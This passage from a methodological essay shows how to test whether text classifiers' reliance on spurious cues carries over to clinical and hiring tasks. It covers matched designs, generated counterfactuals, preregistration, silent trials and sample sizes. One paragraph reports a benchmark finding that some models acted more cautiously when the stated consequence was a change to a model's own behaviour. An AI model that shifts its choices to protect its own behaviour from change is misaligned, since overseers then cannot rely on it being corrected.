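The purely generative classifier was the worst at every size, so the claim from image research did not carry over to these texts. The ranking of the other classifiers was unstable, as the GPT-2 hybrid beat BERT by about 12 points when both were large and trained from scratch but lost by 4 when both were pretrained. The researchers report a single random seed for the language experiments, so such differences are hard to interpret.

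They also report that the smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group, and treat this as a complete failure on the hardest demographic group. But a classifier that called every comment harmless would get the same overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 of 0.833. The model had not learned to recognise toxicity at all, so it had not learned a shortcut from identity to toxicity. The larger generative models' deficit may also partly reflect weakness at the task, since the pretrained one was right on 88.3% of all comments, slightly less than it would have scored by calling them all harmless.

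Results can differ as much between research teams as between types of classifier. With standard training on the same dataset, pretrained BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 44.8% in this study and 59.0% in the UNMASK experiments. This 14-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap between BERT and the generative GPT-2. The two teams used slightly different lists of identities, which may account for part of the gap between their results.

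## How to test transfer on a consequential task

One way to test whether a finding about film reviews holds for hospital notes is to run the same experiment on both. Suppose that editing a cue changes a model's prediction on 5% of the reviews and 15% of the notes. The two tasks differ in their stakes, but also in the length of the texts, the source of the labels, the cue's overlap with real evidence, and the share of positive labels. Any of these five properties could have caused the ten-point difference. If each can take two values, there are 32 kinds of task, and the comparison covers only two of them. Equal rates of changed predictions would be no more informative, because longer texts might weaken the cue's effect while overlap with the evidence strengthens it.

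### Confirming the original result

Elangovan and colleagues adopt the clinical research rule that internal validity comes before external validity. If a drug trial can't show that the drug helped its own participants, there is no effect to look for in other patients.

In a study of phosphorylation, BioBERT's lower precision on new abstracts may not show a failure of transfer, because the model may never have learned to recognise reports of the reaction. A decision tree that saw only surface features could largely reproduce its predictions. The tree agreed with the true labels about equally well on the training data (0.54) and the test data (0.55), because both came from a random split of one dataset and contained the same patterns. If BioBERT mainly followed these patterns, it was not recognising the reaction even on the test set, so it had no such ability to transfer.

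The fall in precision is probably real, although the samples are small. BioBERT was right on 15 of its 24 positive predictions on the test set and on 6 of the 30 that experts checked on new abstracts. The 95% confidence intervals, about 43–79% and 10–37%, don't overlap. The cause is less certain. Elangovan and colleagues chose the surface features after examining BioBERT's predictions, which makes a close match with them more likely. On a second dataset, about proteins and chemicals, the tree matched the true labels (0.48) about as well as it matched BioBERT's predictions (0.51), so it revealed no clear shortcut there.

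Researchers need to run similar checks on low-stakes findings about cues before testing whether those findings transfer. They need to compare a flip rate with the rate from a control edit that changes something equally irrelevant, and to count misses as well as false alarms when evaluating a remedy.

### Changing one property at a time

In a matched design, researchers keep the models, the type of cue and the strength of its association with the label constant, and change one property of the task at a time. They might start with short patient messages that annotators have labeled urgent or not urgent, and plant a clinic's name that agrees with the label in 90% of the training messages. Five further versions would then show what each property contributes:

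| Version | Text length | Label source | Clinic's name | Stated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Short | Annotators | Irrelevant | None |
| Length | Long | Annotators | Irrelevant | None |
| Label source | Short | Past triage decisions | Irrelevant | None |
| Overlap | Short | Annotators | Partly evidence | None |
| Stakes | Short | Annotators | Irrelevant | Serious |
| Combined | Long | Past triage decisions | Partly evidence | Serious |

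Changing even one property takes care, because it can change another. Researchers can lengthen the messages by adding medical history that has no bearing on urgency, but they can't then keep both the cue's number of mentions and its share of the text constant. A one-word name mentioned once makes up 2% of a 50-word message but 0.2% of a 500-word one. Researchers can solve this by running the length test twice, once with the number of mentions held constant and once with the share.

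In the label-source version, only the training labels should come from past triage decisions. The same experts should label the test messages in every version, because a model could score well on labels from past decisions by copying the nurses' habits.

For the overlap version, the name could belong to a clinic that treats heart patients. The name would then be weak but real evidence of urgency, so a good model should give it some weight. Researchers could measure flips only on messages in which other details determine the answer, so that changing the clinic should not change the prediction. They should also report K, the measure of how much difficulty a cue adds, for every version.

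The combined version shows whether the separate effects add up. Suppose the baseline flip rate is 5%, and length, label source and overlap raise it by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, while stated consequences have no effect. If the effects add up, the combined version's flip rate will be 12%. If it is 20%, the properties reinforce one another, and separate tests would underestimate the flip rate on a real task.

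### Stating the consequences

The stakes version is for language models that follow written instructions, because their input can include a statement about the consequences. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) provide a template for it in *ContextAdapt*. They gave 12 language models professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, in low-stakes and high-stakes versions. Severe harm can sometimes justify breaking a professional rule, such as confidentiality, so they wrote both versions to fall on the same side of the rule's documented limits, which kept the correct action the same.

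The models' scores for choosing an appropriate action differed by 10.3 points on average between low and high stakes. Naming the profession or changing the model's role had little effect. The failures were severe but limited to particular cases, so an average alone would not reliably predict the result in any one situation.

This experiment measured whether models chose the right action, not whether they relied on a cue. To measure reliance, researchers would need four versions of each patient message, one for every combination of two clinic names and two statements about the consequences. They would then compare how often changing the clinic name flips the model's decision under each statement. If the high-stakes statement makes a model call more messages urgent regardless of the clinic, the model's accuracy may change while its reliance on the name stays the same. The two statements should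 be about the same length, so that extra text doesn't cause a difference in flip rates.

It is unclear whether models treat such statements as real. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that adding consequences to bets changed the choices of some models, including Opus 5 and Kimi, but could not determine whether the models believed the stakes were real. Several models were more cautious when the consequence was a direct change to a model's behaviour than when it was a loss of computing resources, while others acted the same in both cases. A test should therefore try several statements, including the exact wording the hospital plans to use.

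### What generated texts can replace

Writing matched texts by hand is expensive. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate them for three simulated tasks: diagnosing a disease from a forum post, rating a job applicant from a personal statement, and predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work. For each task, they specify which concepts influence which others and write an equation for each concept. In the nurse data, for example, the equation for years of service is

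T = min(2, max(0, round(0.8A + ε)))

where A is the age group (0, 1 or 2), T is the corresponding group for years of service, and ε is random noise. GPT-4o then writes the interview from the values of all the concepts, a template and a short description of the person.

To create a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, keep the noise, template and description fixed, and recalculate everything that depends on the changed concept. If ε is 0.1, moving a nurse from the oldest age group to the youngest lowers T from 2 (20–25 years of service) to 0 (4–9 years). GPT-4o then writes the interview again. This method lets researchers set exactly how far a cue overlaps with the evidence, which is very hard to do with real texts.

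However, these counterfactual edits can change the correct answer. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's rating through education and work experience, so changing the gender can change the correct rating, and a model may be right to change its prediction. To test reliance on gender itself, researchers would have to change the gender while holding education and experience constant.

Toker and colleagues also compared their counterfactuals with simpler edits, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote an existing text to change one concept. They used each method to estimate which changes affect a classifier most. Estimates from Gemini's edits matched the true order of effects 49% of the time, compared with 74% for a method that searched for a similar existing text with a different value of the concept.

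Earlier researchers had found the opposite on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, where edits by a language model gave the best estimates. Toker and colleagues suggest those edits did well because people had written CEBaB's reference edits, and language models imitate human editing well. This is plausible, but the texts in LIBERTy are also longer and involve at least eight concepts instead of four, so this is another comparison in which several properties changed at once.

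The generated texts are fairly realistic, though more so for some tasks than others. Thirteen graduates checked samples and could find or infer all the intended concept values in the disease posts, 97.9% in the nurse interviews and 84.7% in the job statements. When a model seems to ignore a concept in a job statement, the text may not express it. Toker and colleagues don't claim that their equations describe the real world. Researchers can use generated texts in place of many handwritten pairs to compare methods or isolate one property of a task, but not to learn which cues a particular hospital's notes contain or how strongly those cues predict the label there.

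### Registering predictions

Researchers should commit to a prediction before they see results from the consequential task. They can publish a dated document that specifies the model version, prompt, cue edit, control edit, main measure and analysis. Otherwise, they could choose whichever measure fits their prediction. For instance, when step-by-step prompts reduced false reports of drug use, the gap in false-report rates between notes with and without alcohol use shrank, but the odds ratio rose. Researchers could therefore have concluded that the model relied either less or more on alcohol use.

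Suppose that editing a cue flips 5% of predictions on film reviews and a control edit flips 2%, so the excess is 3 points. Remedy A also leads to 20% lower error costs than remedy B. The predictions for patient messages might then be:

| Finding | Prediction | Outcome that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The excess is at least 1 point | The 95% interval for the excess lies entirely below 1 point |
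| Size | The excess is between 1.5 and 4.5 points | The interval lies entirely outside this range |
| Remedy | A's error costs are at least 5% lower than B's | The interval for A's saving lies entirely below 5% |

An excess of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 9, would confirm the prediction about reliance and refute the one about size. An excess of 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5, would not settle either prediction, so the document should also state a sample size large enough to give a clear answer.

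The prediction about remedies can fail even if the other two succeed. Someone who had seen only the comment-moderation results in the UNMASK experiments, for example, could have wrongly predicted that deep feature reweighting would beat product of experts on inference.

A useful prediction also states the direction of the effect. Older toxicity classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, but two newer language models were more likely to miss abuse when it was about women. A prediction that naming a group affects the output would have been correct for both, although the people affected face different errors.

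### Testing on the real task

The model should receive only the information that exists when someone has to make the decision. Removing suspicious phrases from documents written later, as in the leakage experiments on tribunal judgments, does not adequately replace this restriction. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) applied the restriction to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The language model read only notes written between a patient's admission and the prediction, some of which could be incomplete.

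Experts should then check each counterfactual edit without seeing the model's output. A clinician can judge whether a message is as urgent after the edit as before, and an experienced recruiter can judge whether two résumés still describe equally qualified people. Researchers should report how many edits the experts rejected and for which groups, because if changing a cue often changes the correct answer, the cue may be part of the evidence.

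Researchers also need data from a second hospital or time period in which the cue's association with the label is much weaker or reversed. They have to measure the association in both the original and new data, and use the same model for both.

*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the model has to stay the same. The task was to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return and need admission within nine days. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, GPT-5 mini had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.799 for the best conventional model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of a language model depends on the hospital, but these results also come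 from different language models.

But the language model also differed between the two hospitals. Qwen3-8B, the only language model tested at both, scored below the best conventional model at each (0.713 against 0.723, and 0.730 against 0.799). The Vanderbilt sample also included only 106 patients who returned and needed admission, so the comparison there was imprecise. The study is therefore weak evidence that the hospital made the difference.

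Which model is best can depend on how much weight misses get relative to false alarms, so the people affected should help set that weight before anyone sees the results. Patients may consider a false record of drug use more harmful than the hospital does. If the groups can't agree, researchers can report the weight at which the models' ranking changes.

Finally, the model's results need to be compared with people's results on the same cases. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with clinicians' choices for 493 past admissions. The model followed a preset prescribing standard more closely, but the researchers warn that this does not show that patients would do better. To compare how much people and the model rely on cues, researchers would also need people to judge the edited cases. Each person should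 see only one version of a case, because someone who saw both might notice the edit.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, researchers record a model's outputs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this stage as critical but says it has received less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found a lack of clear guidelines and huge variation in how teams run such trials.

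Besides preventing harm, a silent trial keeps the model from influencing the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. If a sepsis alarm leads a nurse to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a useful alarm will look like a false one. In hiring, an employer that runs a screener silently can see how people it would have rejected perform in the job. (It still won't learn anything about applicants whom the human recruiters rejected.)

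Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, ran a silent trial of a language-model system at a Boston health system. The system used GPT-4.1-mini to check cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy, including heart inflammation and lung inflammation. On 263 older notes, it detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92. In the trial, which ran from May to July 2025, its F1 on 884 new notes was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

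The silent-trial scores also cover whether the clinician blamed the treatment for the side effect and how certain the clinician was. But on the older notes, the system had scored 0.92 and 0.93 on those questions for current side effects, so the broader measure probably doesn't explain the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the mix of patients, the templates for medical records and the way clinicians write. If fewer of the new notes described a side effect, F1 could also have fallen without any change in the error rates, as happened with fake news. Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately would show how much of the fall came from higher error rates.

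The researchers did not test for reliance on cues in the trial, but they could have done so cheaply. On the older notes, a simple list of 779 search terms detected side effects about as well as some of the language models. Running the same list on the new notes would have shown whether those terms had become less reliable. The researchers could also have run the system on an edited copy of each note. Processing all 884 notes cost about $18.50, so processing the edited copies would have cost about the same, though experts would also have needed time to check them.

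Performance doesn't always fall on new cases. The sepsis system had an F1 of 61.0% on past patients and 63.9% on new ones. The system was set up to alert nurses, so this was not a silent trial. The results may differ from those of the cancer study partly because only a few months separated the two groups of sepsis patients, whereas some of the older notes in the cancer study dated from years before the trial.

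A silent trial can find a model's harmful recommendations, but it can't show what people will do with them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could see a language model's recommendations. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

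Gallifant and colleagues studied this question in a separate experiment, in which 17 research staff labeled notes with and without the system's help. With help, their agreement on the current severity of side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy on severity rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that staff agreed more because they anchored on the system's answers. If the system relies on a misleading cue, its users could all make the same mistake, so a human comparison should include cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

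### How many cases are needed

The number of text pairs required to estimate a flip rate is

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected flip rate, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a flip rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point, researchers need

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 pairs

Halving the margin to half a point raises the required number of texts to about 7,300. With a 1-point margin, estimating the excess over a control edit that flips 2% of predictions requires about 2,580 texts, each tested with both edits. This assumes that the two kinds of flip occur independently.

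The 1,825 pairs must also be independent. Three edits to the same message provide less information than one edit to each of three messages, because a model that is unsure about a message may change its answer after any edit. With m edits per message and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three edits per message and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so researchers need 3,650 pairs from about 1,217 messages. The same applies to repeated runs. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of models' answers about liver damage from drugs, collected 141 responses per model in each mode by asking about each of 47 drugs three times. Its main analysis averaged the three answers for each drug, which correctly treats the sample as 47 drugs rather than 141 separate cases.

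Rare outcomes require far more data. If 2% of records are positive, researchers need about 25,000 records to find 500 positives, enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% to within 3.5 percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' data, 1.25% of the sampled visits at Weill Cornell and 1.06% at Vanderbilt were positive, so finding 500 positives would take about 40,000 visits at Weill Cornell and 47,000 at Vanderbilt. A single department may not see that many patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. At that rate, collecting 25,000 admissions would take about 12 years.

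Comparing remedies is harder still, because the most informative cases are those in which the cue misleads the model. If 2% of records are positive and the cue points to the wrong label in a tenth of those positives, 25,000 records contain only 50 such cases. If two remedies give different answers on 10% of these cases, researchers need about 154 cases, or 77,000 records, to estimate the difference in accuracy to within 5 percentage points. Estimating it to within 1 point would take about 3,840 cases, or 1.9 million records.

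Researchers can reduce the work by pooling data from several hospitals or by having experts label more of the records that are likely to be positive. If experts label every record that contains certain keywords but only one in ten of the others, each labeled record without the keywords has to count ten times when researchers calculate the error rates. Otherwise, the results would not reflect the patients the hospital treats.
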